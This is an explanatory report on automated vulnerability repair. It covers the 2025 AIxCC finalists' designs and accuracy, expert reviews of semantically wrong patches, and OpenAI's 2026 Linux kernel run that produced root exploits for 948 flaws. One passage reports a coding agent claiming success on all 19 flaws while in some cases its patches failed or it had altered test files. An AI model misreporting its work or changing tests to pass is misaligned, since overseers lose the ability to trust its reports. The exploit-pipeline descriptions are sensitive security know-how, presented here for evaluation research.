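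Atlantis also accepted two invalid bug reports, while its other six verdicts were correct. It confirmed a report if it found a matching proof and otherwise gave no verdict, so it could never reject a report. It accepted the two invalid reports because it wrongly matched them to real proofs.

Like Mayhem in 2016, Atlantis combined many techniques and lost points because of faults in the surrounding system rather than in its analysis. Mayhem's backlog halted the whole machine for much of the final, while Atlantis's worst faults each affected one project. Inactivity also hurt a system's score more in 2025, because Mayhem's services kept earning points while it was stalled, but Atlantis earned nothing on a challenge unless it submitted something. Mayhem compared several candidate patches and often installed none, whereas Atlantis, with no running service to protect, submitted the first patch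 that passed.

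## Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell: three amounts of freedom for the language model

Patch accuracy among the 2025 finalists ranged from 23% to 100%. One possible explanation is that systems that relied more on language models wrote worse patches. Comparing three systems helps test this. Buttercup used models only for narrow tasks within a fixed workflow, while RoboDuck let agents do most of the work. Artiphishell let models write patches fairly freely but submitted very few of them.

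### Buttercup: small jobs in a fixed order

Trail of Bits divided the work into steps that its engineers understood well and used a language model only where older tools fell short. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company avoided the most powerful reasoning models because it believed that mid-range ones would be good enough if the steps were small.

Buttercup found flaws mainly by fuzzing. Models helped by writing short Python programs that produced promising inputs, for example in the format of a database query. An agent could also try to write a proof itself. Buttercup grouped proofs that crashed the program in similar places, and Trail of Bits describes a further step that merged two groups if the same patch fixed both.

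Buttercup divided repair among several specialized agents. One looked for the root cause, others chose a strategy and wrote the patch, and another examined failed attempts and suggested corrections. The patched program then had to build, pass the project's tests and withstand up to 15 proofs of vulnerability for each sanitizer. Buttercup submitted patches only for flaws it had triggered.

Even with its fixed workflow, Buttercup could write large patches and made heavy use of models. Trail of Bits learned after the contest that one of Buttercup's patches, at over 300 lines, was the largest any team had submitted. Buttercup made over 100,000 requests to language models at a cost of $21,100, nearly twice what RoboDuck spent, even though Buttercup stopped working earlier.

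### RoboDuck: agents from start to finish

Theori's team included people who had worked on Mayhem, the 2016 winner, but they used fuzzing and other older methods mainly as a backup. Theori (2025) calls the design "LLM-first". The team chose it partly because the system would improve as language models did, with no extra work.

RoboDuck's search usually started from a suspected bug rather than a crash. Infer, a tool that analyzes code without running it, listed operations it could not prove safe. About 99.9% of its reports were false alarms. Language models also read the code, either one function at a time or in large blocks, and added more possible bugs to the list.

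RoboDuck sorted these reports by asking a model whether each one was "likely" or "unlikely" to be real, then converting the probabilities the model gave those two words into a score between 0 and 1. Scoring cost about $0.001 per report, while an investigation by an agent cost about $0.50, so RoboDuck investigated only the highest-scoring 20%, within a budget. For 10,000 reports, the two stages would cost about $1,010, compared with $5,000 for investigating every report.

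RoboDuck then sent each surviving report to a proof-writing agent and a patching agent at the same time. It could therefore have a patch ready before it had confirmed that the flaw was real. It ran the proof-writing agent on three different models and stopped the other runs when one succeeded. If a proof arrived after the patch, RoboDuck tested the patch against it. If the patch failed, the patching agent started again, and the new patch had to stop that proof too.

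Four systems besides Theori's, including Buttercup and Artiphishell, had agents that used language models to write proofs directly, according to Zhang and colleagues, who had the code of all seven systems. Theori was wrong to write that no other team had done this.

RoboDuck's agents also had less freedom than the label "LLM-first" suggests. They could browse the code only through tools Theori wrote for the purpose. The proof-writing agent could not read the code at all and had to ask another agent about it. A proof counted only if it crashed the program. Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* explains that the company thought it risky to use language models naively in critical parts of the system.

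### Artiphishell: strict checks before submission

Shellphish, the team behind Mechanical Phish in 2016, built Artiphishell. The ACTION AI Institute, whose research the system drew on, says the team's members came from the University of California, Santa Barbara, Arizona State University and Purdue University. Artiphishell had 53 components and covered more techniques than any rival.

Artiphishell wrote patches in two ways. In one, agents explored the code and developed a repair over many steps. In the other, program analysis selected the relevant code and a model wrote a patch in a single attempt. Artiphishell collected candidate patches from both, whereas Atlantis stopped at the first patch that worked.

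Each candidate patch had to build, pass the project's tests and withstand up to 20 inputs that triggered the original flaw. A language model also checked whether the patch was superficial, easy to bypass or likely to have side effects. Finally, Artiphishell fuzzed the patched program for five minutes.

In the nickname example, this last check would probably catch the patch that enlarges the space from 64 bytes to 128, because a fuzzer would soon try a longer nickname and crash the program again. Even with more fuzzing, it would miss the patch that limits nicknames to 32 bytes, because that patch turns away valid users without causing a crash.

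Artiphishell waited at least an hour before submitting a patch so that more proofs could arrive. Because submissions were worth fewer points over time, waiting an hour reduced a patch's maximum score from 6 points to 5.5 on a proposed change, or to 5.75 on a whole project. Artiphishell's patches earned 4.9 points each on average, compared with 5.5 for Atlantis's. The loss was modest, but only 11 of Artiphishell's patches counted.

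### The accuracy of all seven systems

The patch counts and percentages below come from Zhang and colleagues, whose figures exclude duplicates. The numbers of correct patches and the totals are calculated from those figures. The last two columns show whether each system could submit patches without a proof and whether it calculated the smallest set of patches that would cover its proofs.

| System | Counted patches | Correct | Accuracy | Patches without a proof | Smallest set of patches |
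|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 37 | 31 | 83.8% | No | Yes |
| Buttercup | 24 | 19 | 79.2% | No | Yes |
| RoboDuck | 63 | 20 | 31.7% | Yes | No |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% | Yes | No |
| Artiphishell | 11 | 11 | 100% | No | Yes |
| BugBuster | 4 | 3 | 75.0% | No | Yes |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% | Yes | No |
| All seven | 202 | 99 | 49.0% | | |

RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain account for 89 of the 103 incorrect patches, so the overall figure of 49% does not describe a typical system. The other five systems together got 65 of 79 patches right, or 82%. Trail of Bits advertised more than 90% accuracy for Buttercup, which is close to the figure for its proofs, not its patches.

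Artiphishell's perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only 11 patches. If each patch had had an 84% chance of being right, the same as Atlantis's, Artiphishell would still have got all 11 right about one time in seven. Zhang and colleagues attribute the record partly to its strict filtering and partly to the particular flaws it happened to patch.

A team based at Texas A&M University built FuzzingBrain, which had a simple architecture of 23 separate strategies, each a Python script. Language models wrote over 90% of its code. Donaldson, Gu and Huang (2025) report that it found 28 flaws, six of them previously unknown, and patched 14. Trail of Bits estimates that language models directly produced about 90% of its proofs of vulnerability, with fuzzing as a fallback.

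BugBuster used fuzzing and program analysis to find flaws, and models to repair them. It tried 16 combinations of settings for the information in the prompt and the randomness of the model's output. It was the only finalist that did not run the projects' own tests on its patches. It had only four counted patches, too few to tell how much skipping the tests mattered.

Lacrosse was an updated version of a system almost ten years old. It tried cheaper language models first and moved to more expensive ones if they failed. Its three counted patches provide very little evidence about the design.

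### Patches without a proof

The final allowed patches without proofs, so a system could try to repair a flaw it suspected but could not trigger. The system then had no crash to test the patch against, and the flaw might not have been real.

RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse all took this risk, but their builders limited it by having each system delay these patches, partly to allow time for a proof to turn up. The table shows the most that such a patch could earn after the delay, compared with 6 points for an immediate one.

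| System | Earliest submission | Other limits | Maximum on a 6-hour challenge | Maximum on a 12-hour challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDuck | After 45 minutes | Depended on how well its patches with proofs were doing | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| FuzzingBrain | Halfway through | Review by a language model and 25 seconds of fuzzing | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Lacrosse | 30 minutes before the deadline | Agreement among several models | 3.3 | 3.1 |

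Before the results came out, Trail of Bits used interviews with the other finalists to work out their strategies, and concluded that RoboDuck would submit at most two speculative patches for each one backed by a proof. Even within that limit, accuracy could be as low as 33% if every patch with a proof were right and every speculative one wrong. RoboDuck's actual accuracy was close to that, but the match may be a coincidence, since the published results do not separate the two kinds of patch.

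Team Atlanta credits RoboDuck's speculative patching with three correct patches that had no proof, and was impressed enough to want to explore the method further. Nobody can calculate a success rate without the number of attempts. In the one small sample available, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain submitted three bundles that paired a patch with one of the organizers' warnings and included no proof, and only one of the three was correct.

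A system could also repair an unproven flaw without setting out to. Three systems did this in shadowsocks-libev, where the organizers had put the same error in five places. Two of the three started a patch only when they had proof of a flaw, but proof of one error was enough for them to recognize and fix the others.

### Whether freedom explains the errors

In the table, Buttercup, with its fixed workflow, was right 79% of the time, and RoboDuck 32%. Most of that gap probably comes from what the systems submitted, not from how well their models could repair code, so it is weak evidence that more freedom means worse patches.

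Zhang and colleagues found that RoboDuck's and FuzzingBrain's errors came in bursts on one or two challenges. They think the likely cause was a strategy such as generating many patches in parallel without properly removing duplicates. Ten versions of the same mistaken repair would then count as ten errors, so the error rate per submission would greatly exaggerate how often these systems misunderstood a flaw.

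The bundles support this explanation. RoboDuck paired 18 patches with proofs, and 16 of the pairs were correct, compared with all 18 of Buttercup's. On this measure, the gap between the two systems is 11 percentage points instead of 47.

That comparison favors RoboDuck somewhat, because a team could leave its doubtful patches out of the bundles. DARPA's rules also counted a pair as correct if the patch stopped just the one proof it was paired with. But a bundle's value depended on its patch's value, and RoboDuck needed at least 11 of the 16 patches to pass the full grading to earn its 49.8 bundle points. The true number is probably higher, since few submissions earned the maximum.

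RoboDuck gave agents more of the work and still produced many good patches, although it also submitted many bad ones. The Java scores are the fairest comparison available, because all but one of the planted Java flaws arrived in the first two batches, when most of the systems were still working. RoboDuck earned 49.8 points for Java patches, compared with 57.5 for Atlantis and 26.7 for Buttercup. It also scored higher than any other system for finding Java flaws.

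Artiphishell also does not fit the theory well. One of its two patching methods was fully agentic, and none of its counted patches was wrong. In laboratory tests, Zhang and colleagues compared the general-purpose coding agent Claude Code with a simpler agent specialized in security repairs, using the same language model for both. Among patches that passed the automatic checks, manual review found errors in 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the other agent's. The difference is too small to show that general-purpose agents are better, but it gives no reason to think they are worse.

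The rules for when to submit a patch, which people had set in advance, seem to explain the differences in accuracy better. The last two columns of the accuracy table show that the three systems with the lowest accuracy were the only ones that submitted patches without proofs and the only ones that did not calculate a smallest set of patches. Seven systems are too few to separate the effects of these two choices, and Lacrosse, with three patches, adds almost no evidence. Theori and the FuzzingBrain team also had little reason to be stricter, because the accuracy multiplier penalized mistakes only lightly.

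None of this rules out a smaller effect of freedom on quality. The contest did not run the experiment needed to measure one, which would give a single model the same flaws and proofs, vary only how much of the process it controlled, and apply the same checks before submission.

### Why the organizers rejected patches

No published breakdown shows how many of the 103 incorrect patches left the flaw in place and how many damaged the program. Under the scoring rules, a patch counted as inaccurate if it did not build, failed to remove any known flaw, or broke a rule, for example by altering the tests. The count left out patches that failed the functionality tests.

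Most of the 103 therefore probably failed to build or left a flaw in place, and the accuracy figures are almost no use for judging how often patches damaged a program's functions.

The teams' own accounts don't fill this gap. Theori's description of RoboDuck, published on the day of the results, does not analyze the system's rejected patches. Trail of Bits was still waiting for DARPA's data when it wrote about Buttercup's performance. The organizers' logs are incomplete because teams chose which records to upload. Zhang and colleagues usually could not determine why a system had failed on a particular flaw.

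### The outages

The organizers' records show no activity from Buttercup after the third of the seven batches, or from RoboDuck after the fourth. These two designs, the most and least restricted of the three, probably stopped for the same reason.

Wireshark, a network analyzer, probably caused both failures by filling the systems' disks. Its first challenge arrived in the third batch. Wireshark has 4.9 million lines of code, and a single build produced 47 test programs of about 455 megabytes each, or roughly 21 gigabytes. Zhang and colleagues give it as an example of a project that could exhaust a system's disk space or memory, and they suspect that RoboDuck had trouble with it. The logs are incomplete, so some doubt remains about both failures.

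RoboDuck's design would have multiplied the problem because it needed separate builds for debugging, measuring which code an input reached, static analysis and each sanitizer, plus another for every patch it tried. Five builds of Wireshark would take up more than 100 gigabytes. RoboDuck also sent files between its machines over the network, and one process managed thousands of workers across a fixed set of machines. Theori chose fixed machines to make the system more predictable, since no engineer could monitor it.

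Both teams knew that reliability would be a problem. Trail of Bits had rebuilt Buttercup almost from scratch after the semifinal, partly to make it more robust. Theori wrote that the main failures it had to fix were in the supporting code rather than in its overall approach. Every team had also had three practice rounds in which to run its system without human help.

Lacrosse failed more completely, crashing after it ran out of resources. It had only one counted proof, three patches and one bundle in the whole final. Artiphishell kept running, but it lost some results to a configuration error and missed flaws that ordinary fuzzing could find. Zhang and colleagues argue that Shellphish sacrificed reliability by building too many components.

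These failures also make the accuracy figures harder to compare. Atlantis's patches came from all seven batches, while Buttercup's and RoboDuck's came only from the earlier ones. The later batches included many Wireshark flaws that the organizers had designed to test patching and the removal of duplicates, and nobody knows how accurately the other two systems would have repaired them.

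## Patches that passed the tests and were still wrong

AIxCC's accuracy figures barely show how often patches damage a program. The surest way to find out is to have people who know the code read the patches. In a 2026 review, Zhang and colleagues had experts do this with patches for the 63 flaws the organizers planted for the final. The patches came from the laboratory test of two coding agents mentioned earlier, not from the finalists' submissions.

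The agents were the general-purpose Claude Code and Atlantis's MultiRetrieval. Both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model whose training data predates the final. Each agent received a proof of every flaw and had three runs per flaw, with up to three patches per run. A patch passed the automatic checks if the program built, the proof no longer triggered the flaw, and the program passed the functionality tests. Two experts then looked for semantically wrong patches, which pass such checks but leave the real flaw in place or change what the program does.

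| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a patch that passed every automatic check | 53 of 63 | 57 of 63 |
| Of those, semantically wrong | 20 (37.7%) | 26 (45.6%) |
| Correctly repaired | 33 | 31 |
| Language model costs | $120 | $222 |
| Time spent on expert review | One person-week | One person-week |

MultiRetrieval was the better agent on the automatic checks alone, but the experts ranked the other agent higher. The experts' time was also by far the larger expense.

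### The errors

The simplest error was to stop the crash without fixing its cause. Several planted flaws in the PDF library PDFBox let a crafted file send the program into an endless loop. The agents often capped the number of repetitions, which stopped the program in time to pass the check but left the faulty logic in place. A long legitimate document might also reach the cap.

Other patches fixed only part of the flaw. In libexif, which reads the information stored with photographs, a shared memory-handling function left a pointer to memory the program had already released. The agents patched the code that called the function instead of the function itself, so other callers could still trigger the problem. In PDFBox, a flaw let an XML document make the program fetch outside files. The agents turned on some of the XML parser's protections but omitted a critical one.

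Some patches removed the flaw but damaged something else. One patch to the image library libavif produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures because it mishandled the neighboring pixels that color conversion depends on. In Commons Compress, a library for archive files, an attacker could use links in an archive to reach files outside the destination folder. A correct patch would check where each link leads without changing it. The agent's patch instead rewrote relative links as absolute ones. The files would still extract normally, but the links would break if the user later moved the folder.

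A few patches added new bugs. In the privacy tool shadowsocks-libev, an extra "break" statement made part of the encoding code unreachable. In systemd, a patch deleted an instruction that released memory, which caused a memory leak. DARPA had warned against a nearly identical repair in its scoring guide.

The agents also lacked knowledge that a maintainer would have. A network packet can include a field giving its length, which an attacker can falsify. Some patches to the network analyzer Wireshark used this length as if the program had verified it.

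Zhang and colleagues do not report how common each type of error was. The types also overlap, and a single flaw in systemd produced three of them.

### Why the tests missed them

Before the repair, nobody had a reason to write the tests that would catch these errors. A test would catch the wrong colors only if it compared the right pixels in the right kind of image. A test for the rewritten links would have to inspect the links or move the folder after extraction. A memory leak may do no visible harm in a short test, and catching the unprotected callers in libexif would require a second proof that reached the flaw through one of them.

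Le, Shi and Xing (2026) give an example from the programming language PHP in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*. PHP's range function builds a list of values between two endpoints. If one endpoint was the number 9.9 and the other an empty list, PHP treated both as text and crashed. The maintainers corrected the check for whether the endpoints were text. A more defensive patch would instead return an error, just before the crash, unless both endpoints were text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP is supposed to accept the number 9.9 and the text "0" as endpoints, and the defensive patch rejects that pair. Only a test that the maintainers added with their fix distinguishes the two patches.

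The researchers, one of whom belonged to the AIxCC finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects for which such tests existed and had three Claude models write patches. Pass rates on the projects' older tests were between 95% and 97% for all three models. But 33% to 44% of the patches that stopped the crash, depending on the model, failed the tests the maintainers had added.

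In October, Pogorelec (2026) described the study for a wider audience in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* and also gave a failure rate of roughly four in ten for the best model. That rate is for all 112 bugs, including those where the program still crashed, while the 33% is only for patches that stopped the crash.

A proof helped the agent stop the crash much more than it helped it repair the program. On the 62 Go bugs, the oldest of the three models stopped the crash in 43 cases without a proof and passed the maintainers' tests in 26. With a readable proof, it stopped the crash in 59 and passed the tests in 30.

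These tests can also be too strict and may reject a sound patch that differs from the maintainers' own. Le and colleagues therefore treat their pass rates as a lower bound on patch quality. giovannigatti (2026) tested five models on 20 real vulnerabilities and later found that five of the security tests had rejected valid fixes. Correcting those tests raised each model's success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points.

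### Whether the contest systems did better

In the contest, 16% of Atlantis's counted patches and 21% of Buttercup's were wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe this as substantially better than the 38% and 46% in their laboratory test, although the two sets of figures measure different things.

| | Laboratory review | Contest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Flaws, with three runs combined | Submitted patches, without duplicates |
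| Which flaws | All 63 planted flaws, with a proof supplied | Flaws that the system chose to patch, planted or not |
| Patches that failed to build or stop the crash | Left out | Counted as wrong |
| Patches that failed the functionality tests | Left out | Left out |
| Main evidence of an error | Experts reading the code | Proofs from all the teams and the organizers |

The contest was stricter than the laboratory review in that it counted some errors the review excluded and tested patches against more proofs. But a patch that quietly changed the colors in an image could probably still pass as correct. The finalists also mostly patched flaws that they had triggered, which were probably easier to repair on average. And MultiRetrieval was part of Atlantis, so the comparison is partly between a system and one of its own components.

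*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a fairer test because it ran Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and eight general-purpose agents on the same 213 flaws in C and C++ code. It included only flaws whose correct repair lay outside the functions listed in the crash report, so an agent could not succeed just by patching the place where the program failed.

The researchers also wanted to keep the models from reproducing memorized fixes. On an older benchmark built from public flaws, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely matched the original developers' fixes, so the researchers moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it.

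A patch counted as a solution only if it stopped other crashing inputs that a fuzzer had found for the same flaw and behaved like a known good repair. To meet the second condition, it had to pass the same unit tests and produce the same output on harmless inputs. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Agent | Stopped the original crash | Solved the task | Share of crash-stopping patches that were wrong |
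|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% | 39% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% | 42% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 48.4% | 47% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 42.7% | 41% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 29.6% | 36% |

The contest systems solved fewer tasks than the best general-purpose agents, even though Atlantis could spend up to $20 per task and the others only $5. When their patches stopped a crash, they were wrong about as often as the agents' patches. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the contest systems, which ran on newer models than their builders had designed them for. RoboDuck gave up if a patch failed to apply, and Buttercup could not find the relevant code in almost a quarter of the tasks. Still, the results give no reason to think that specialized systems write more trustworthy patches.

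The most common mistake was adding a narrow check close to the crash, which Codex did in 41 of its 81 patches that stopped the original crash but were still wrong. Buttercup made a cruder mistake in nDPI, a library that identifies types of network traffic. Its patch prevented an overflow by deleting the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

An example from the older benchmark shows why such flaws are difficult. The programming language mruby translates a program into simple instructions, then runs them. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby should pack them into a list, but because of a wrong number in the translation step, it sometimes left them loose. It crashed later, while running the program, when it tried to read one of the loose arguments as a list. The agent added a check at that point that the argument was a list. This stopped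 the original crash, but other parts of mruby that read arguments had no such check. If the first argument happened to be a list, the program carried on with the wrong data and reported no error.

*Prism* (2026), a paper on another of Atlantis's agents, found a similar pattern in 92 AIxCC flaws. Prism fixed 13 of the 21 flaws (62%) whose repair lay outside the crash report and 64 of the other 71 (90%). The rates in PatchBench are therefore probably worse than a maintainer would see across an ordinary mix of flaws.

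Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%. All 11 agents failed on the same 67 tasks.

Stricter automatic checks help more, but they have limits. Comparing each patched program's output with that of a correctly repaired version caught many patches that had passed every other check. Without that comparison, the average success rate would have been 8 points higher. When the researchers read the patches that had passed every check, they found that about 7% of those from Codex and Atlantis still left part of the cause in place. A maintainer facing a new flaw also has no correct repair to compare against. The maintainer could use the unpatched program instead, as Mayhem did in 2016, but the unpatched program's behavior is not always correct.

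*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) also found that a general-purpose agent did best. The researchers, from the university behind FuzzingBrain, compared four designs on 19 Java flaws from AIxCC, each introduced by a recent code change.

| Design | With GPT-5 | With Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow (FuzzingBrain) | 12 | 10 |
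| Single specialized agent | 12 | 13 |
| Several specialized agents | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Code | Not tested | 16 |

In this study, a patch counted as successful if it stopped the crash and passed the functionality tests. If 38% of Claude Code's 16 successful patches were semantically wrong, the rate found in the expert review, only about 10 would be real repairs. This is a rough guess, since the model was newer and the flaws were different.

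Claude Code also reported success on all 19 flaws. When the researchers ran the tests themselves, they found three cases in which the patched program failed or the agent had changed the test files. In ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, the flaw was an endless loop triggered by a malformed address. Claude Code made one change and accepted it without trying all the proofs. An agent's report of success is therefore poor evidence that its patch passes even the automatic checks, which are a weak standard.

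### Six hard vulnerabilities

The worst figures come from *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by the security company 1Password (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet). The study used six serious vulnerabilities disclosed between March and May 2026, too recently for the models to have learned the fixes in training. They included the Linux kernel flaw known as Copy Fail and a flaw in Google Chrome, and all six needed changes in several places.

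GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts to patch every vulnerability, or 6,480 in total. The researchers excluded 400 in which the model had looked for the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), a summary the company later revised, gives these results for the remaining 6,080.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
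|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and nothing else changed | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed the program's behavior | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%. The actual rate was lower partly because many prompts deliberately contained wrong information about the cause or the remedy. Developers sometimes give an agent bad advice, but nobody knows how often, so the average depends on an arbitrary mix of prompts. The rate of clean fixes was 31% with correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance.

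More than a third of the patches that did fix the vulnerability were fragile. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, an attacker's text could reach a component that executed it as code. The models often tried to neutralize certain characters in the text, but a proper repair would replace the component with a restricted one so that no text could do harm.

The study's main weakness is its grading. The two models graded their own and each other's patches, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that quotes the later pages of the original paper, reports that the automatic grades matched the researchers' judgment only 65.9% of the time.

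Most of the grading errors the paper documents made the patches look better than they were. For Copy Fail, the graders used the kernel developers' first fix as the reference answer. That fix contained a small counting error, which the developers corrected in their next change. A direct comparison of the code showed the same error in 248 of the models' 783 patches, but the graders had noticed it in only 24 of those 248. In Chrome, many patches that the graders passed as clean had only moved the flaw to another part of the code.

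So 26% is not a reliable estimate, even for these six vulnerabilities. It would be a mistake to apply it to ordinary flaws, many of which can be fixed by adding a length check. But the study shows that models can be very bad judges of patches, and several AIxCC finalists used a model as a reviewer. Anthropic, which made one of the two models, told 1Password that checks should run the software instead of inspecting it, and that experts should remain the final reviewers for now.

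### Whether stronger models have lowered the rate

The best evidence on progress comes from Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), which repeats the expert review on newer models' patches for the 63 planted flaws. Some people worked on both reviews, so the standards were probably similar. The team tested ten combinations of four agent programs and five models, all current in February 2026. Each combination had one run per flaw, with up to three attempts. The team reviewed all 630 resulting patches by hand, and a second person checked 456 of them.

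The best combinations of model and agent program correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier review. About 20% of their passing patches were wrong, down from 38%. The improvement in correct repairs is probably somewhat larger than it looks, because the earlier agent had three attempts at each flaw. But the weakest combination repaired about 36 flaws, and around 40% of its passing patches were wrong, no better than in the earlier review. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent program.

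Two later studies also allow comparisons between older and newer models running in the same agent program. These studies report higher rates, partly because they count every patch that stopped the crash, whether or not it passed the project's tests.

| Test | Older model | Wrong | Newer model | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted AIxCC flaws, expert review | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% | Best combinations of early 2026 | About 20% |
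| 112 past bugs, maintainers' tests | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 44% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 33% |
| 213 flaws with a distant cause | GPT-5 | 56% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% |
| 213 flaws with a distant cause | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | Claude Opus 4.8 | 48% |

Stronger models have clearly lowered the rate of wrong patches, but they remained common in every test. Models released since then may do better. The counts from Le and colleagues, which underlie the second row, also show a less encouraging trend.

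| Outcome for the 112 bugs | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The program still crashed | 25 | 11 |
| The crash stopped, but the maintainers' tests failed | 38 | 33 |
| The patch passed the maintainers' tests | 49 | 68 |

The newer model made far fewer mistakes that rerunning the proof would catch than the older model did, but nearly as many hidden ones, so the hidden share of failures rose from 60% to 75%. A user who checks only for crashes would see the failure rate fall from 22% to 10% and might conclude that the problem was almost solved.

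The kinds of error have changed little. Team Atlanta found 145 semantically wrong patches and sorted them as follows, with some patches in more than one group.

| Error | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behavior | 55 |
| Treated the symptom and left the cause | 38 |
| Added a check that was too weak or incomplete | 28 |
| Used the wrong function or data type | 15 |
| Chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 |
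| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

Several agents correctly added a missing check but also made the function return early, so it skipped work it still needed to do. Others enlarged a block of memory instead of correcting the calculation that overflowed it, like the third patch in the nickname example at the start. Many agents again trusted the length stated in a Wireshark packet. In the logging library Log4j, a message could make the program load code from another computer. Many agents limited how it could do this, but the right fix was to turn the feature off.

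The team also had a model choose among patches from several agents, all of which had passed the automatic checks. They told the model only that some of the patches might be wrong. On flaws where at least one agent had gone wrong, the model's choices were nearly always better than any single agent's patches and otherwise tied with the best agent's, though the gains over the best agent were modest. Three candidates worked about as well as ten. Selection cannot help when every candidate is wrong. In the contest, Atlantis had instead submitted the first patch that passed, partly because waiting reduced its score. Outside a contest, a better patch would often be worth an extra hour.

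### How often people get it wrong

Human programmers write bad patches too, but none of these studies gave people the same flaws under the same conditions, so they can't show how the agents compare. If one in five of the patches people considered finished were wrong, the best agents of early 2026 would be no worse on that measure, and much faster.

Most of these studies could not have detected human errors, because they treat the maintainers' fix as the right answer. Le and colleagues included a bug in their collection only if the official fix passed every test, so human fixes score 100% on their measure by design. While preparing PatchBench, Shen and colleagues found that developers' security fixes did not always remove the cause of the vulnerability. They discarded those tasks but did not report how many there were.

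The Copy Fail error is one definite human failure. flyingpenguin cites another from the 1Password paper, in which the maintainers of the web server freenginx replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own, which let a user crash the server. flyingpenguin concludes that the human success rate in the paper is zero out of two. Two cases are far too few to establish a rate, especially when people discuss them because something went wrong. They do show that an official fix can be flawed, and that some patches in these studies may have lost marks for differing from a flawed official fix.

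Even if people and machines had the same error rate, machines' mistakes might be more dangerous. The 145 wrong patches in Team Atlanta's review came from ten combinations of agents and models but concerned only 34 of the 63 flaws. Because different agents often failed on the same flaws, agreement between them is weaker evidence that a patch is correct than agreement between independent reviewers would be. An organization that used one model to repair thousands of programs could also repeat the same mistake in all of them.

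## Automated repair outside the contests: the Linux kernel and other open-source projects in 2026

In the laboratory studies, a wrong patch harmed nobody, and experts could spend days looking for it. Maintainers of real projects have to decide whether to accept a patch that millions of people may run. In 2026, some maintainers were receiving hundreds of machine-written patches.

In October, OpenAI ran an automated system on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. The system looked for local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone with a limited account on a computer take full control of it. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November, reports that one run confirmed 948 such flaws and generated patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million in model use. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports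 that the system used a specialized security model that OpenAI had not released.

### From 40 million lines to 948 patches

Language-model agents did all the work up to the final review. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes how scout agents picked out promising parts of the code and analyst agents searched them for suspicious logic. Other agents tried to reproduce each suspected flaw on an isolated virtual machine, then tested whether it gave full control. Agents also drafted patches for people to review.

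The first figure in the table comes from a Russian-language report, OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). The others come from Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026).

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Choosing code to examine | 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel |
| Looking for suspicious logic | 2,308 suspected flaws |
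| Reproducing the flaws | 1,724 reproduced |
| Testing for full control | 1,169 working exploits, from 948 distinct flaws |
| Writing patches | Patches for the 948 flaws |

About a quarter of the suspected flaws failed at the third stage. Some were presumably false alarms, and others may have been real flaws that the agents could not trigger. OpenAI then compared the exploits and the fixes they needed, and traced the 1,169 exploits to 948 separate flaws.

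Earlier runs had found far fewer. In June, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reported 24 working exploits of this kind for the kernel. In July, a run with the model GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The October run cost more than twice as much in total but only about $1,280 per flaw, even though kernel developers had had three more months to fix flaws. Evidently, the next model could still find many new flaws after developers had repaired a few hundred.

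The price is also lower than in AIxCC, where the seven systems together spent about $6,600 per repaired flaw. The AIxCC figure, however, included cloud computing and counted only flaws for which the organizers had accepted a patch. OpenAI's figure covers the use of the model and counts every flaw for which the agents wrote a patch, whether or not the patch was correct.

### How far the patches got

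Reviewers can test a patch by running a working exploit against the patched program, but many of the wrong patches in the laboratory studies passed that kind of test. OpenAI's description of the 948 flaws as validated means only that agents had shown the flaws to be real, and doesn't cover whether the patches were correct.

Checking the patches therefore depended heavily on people. OpenNET reports that a person examined every exploit and patch in the last stage. Radar Digital reports that researchers had to review the results before sending them to the kernel maintainers. It also reports that OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports and proposed patches, starting with the most serious.

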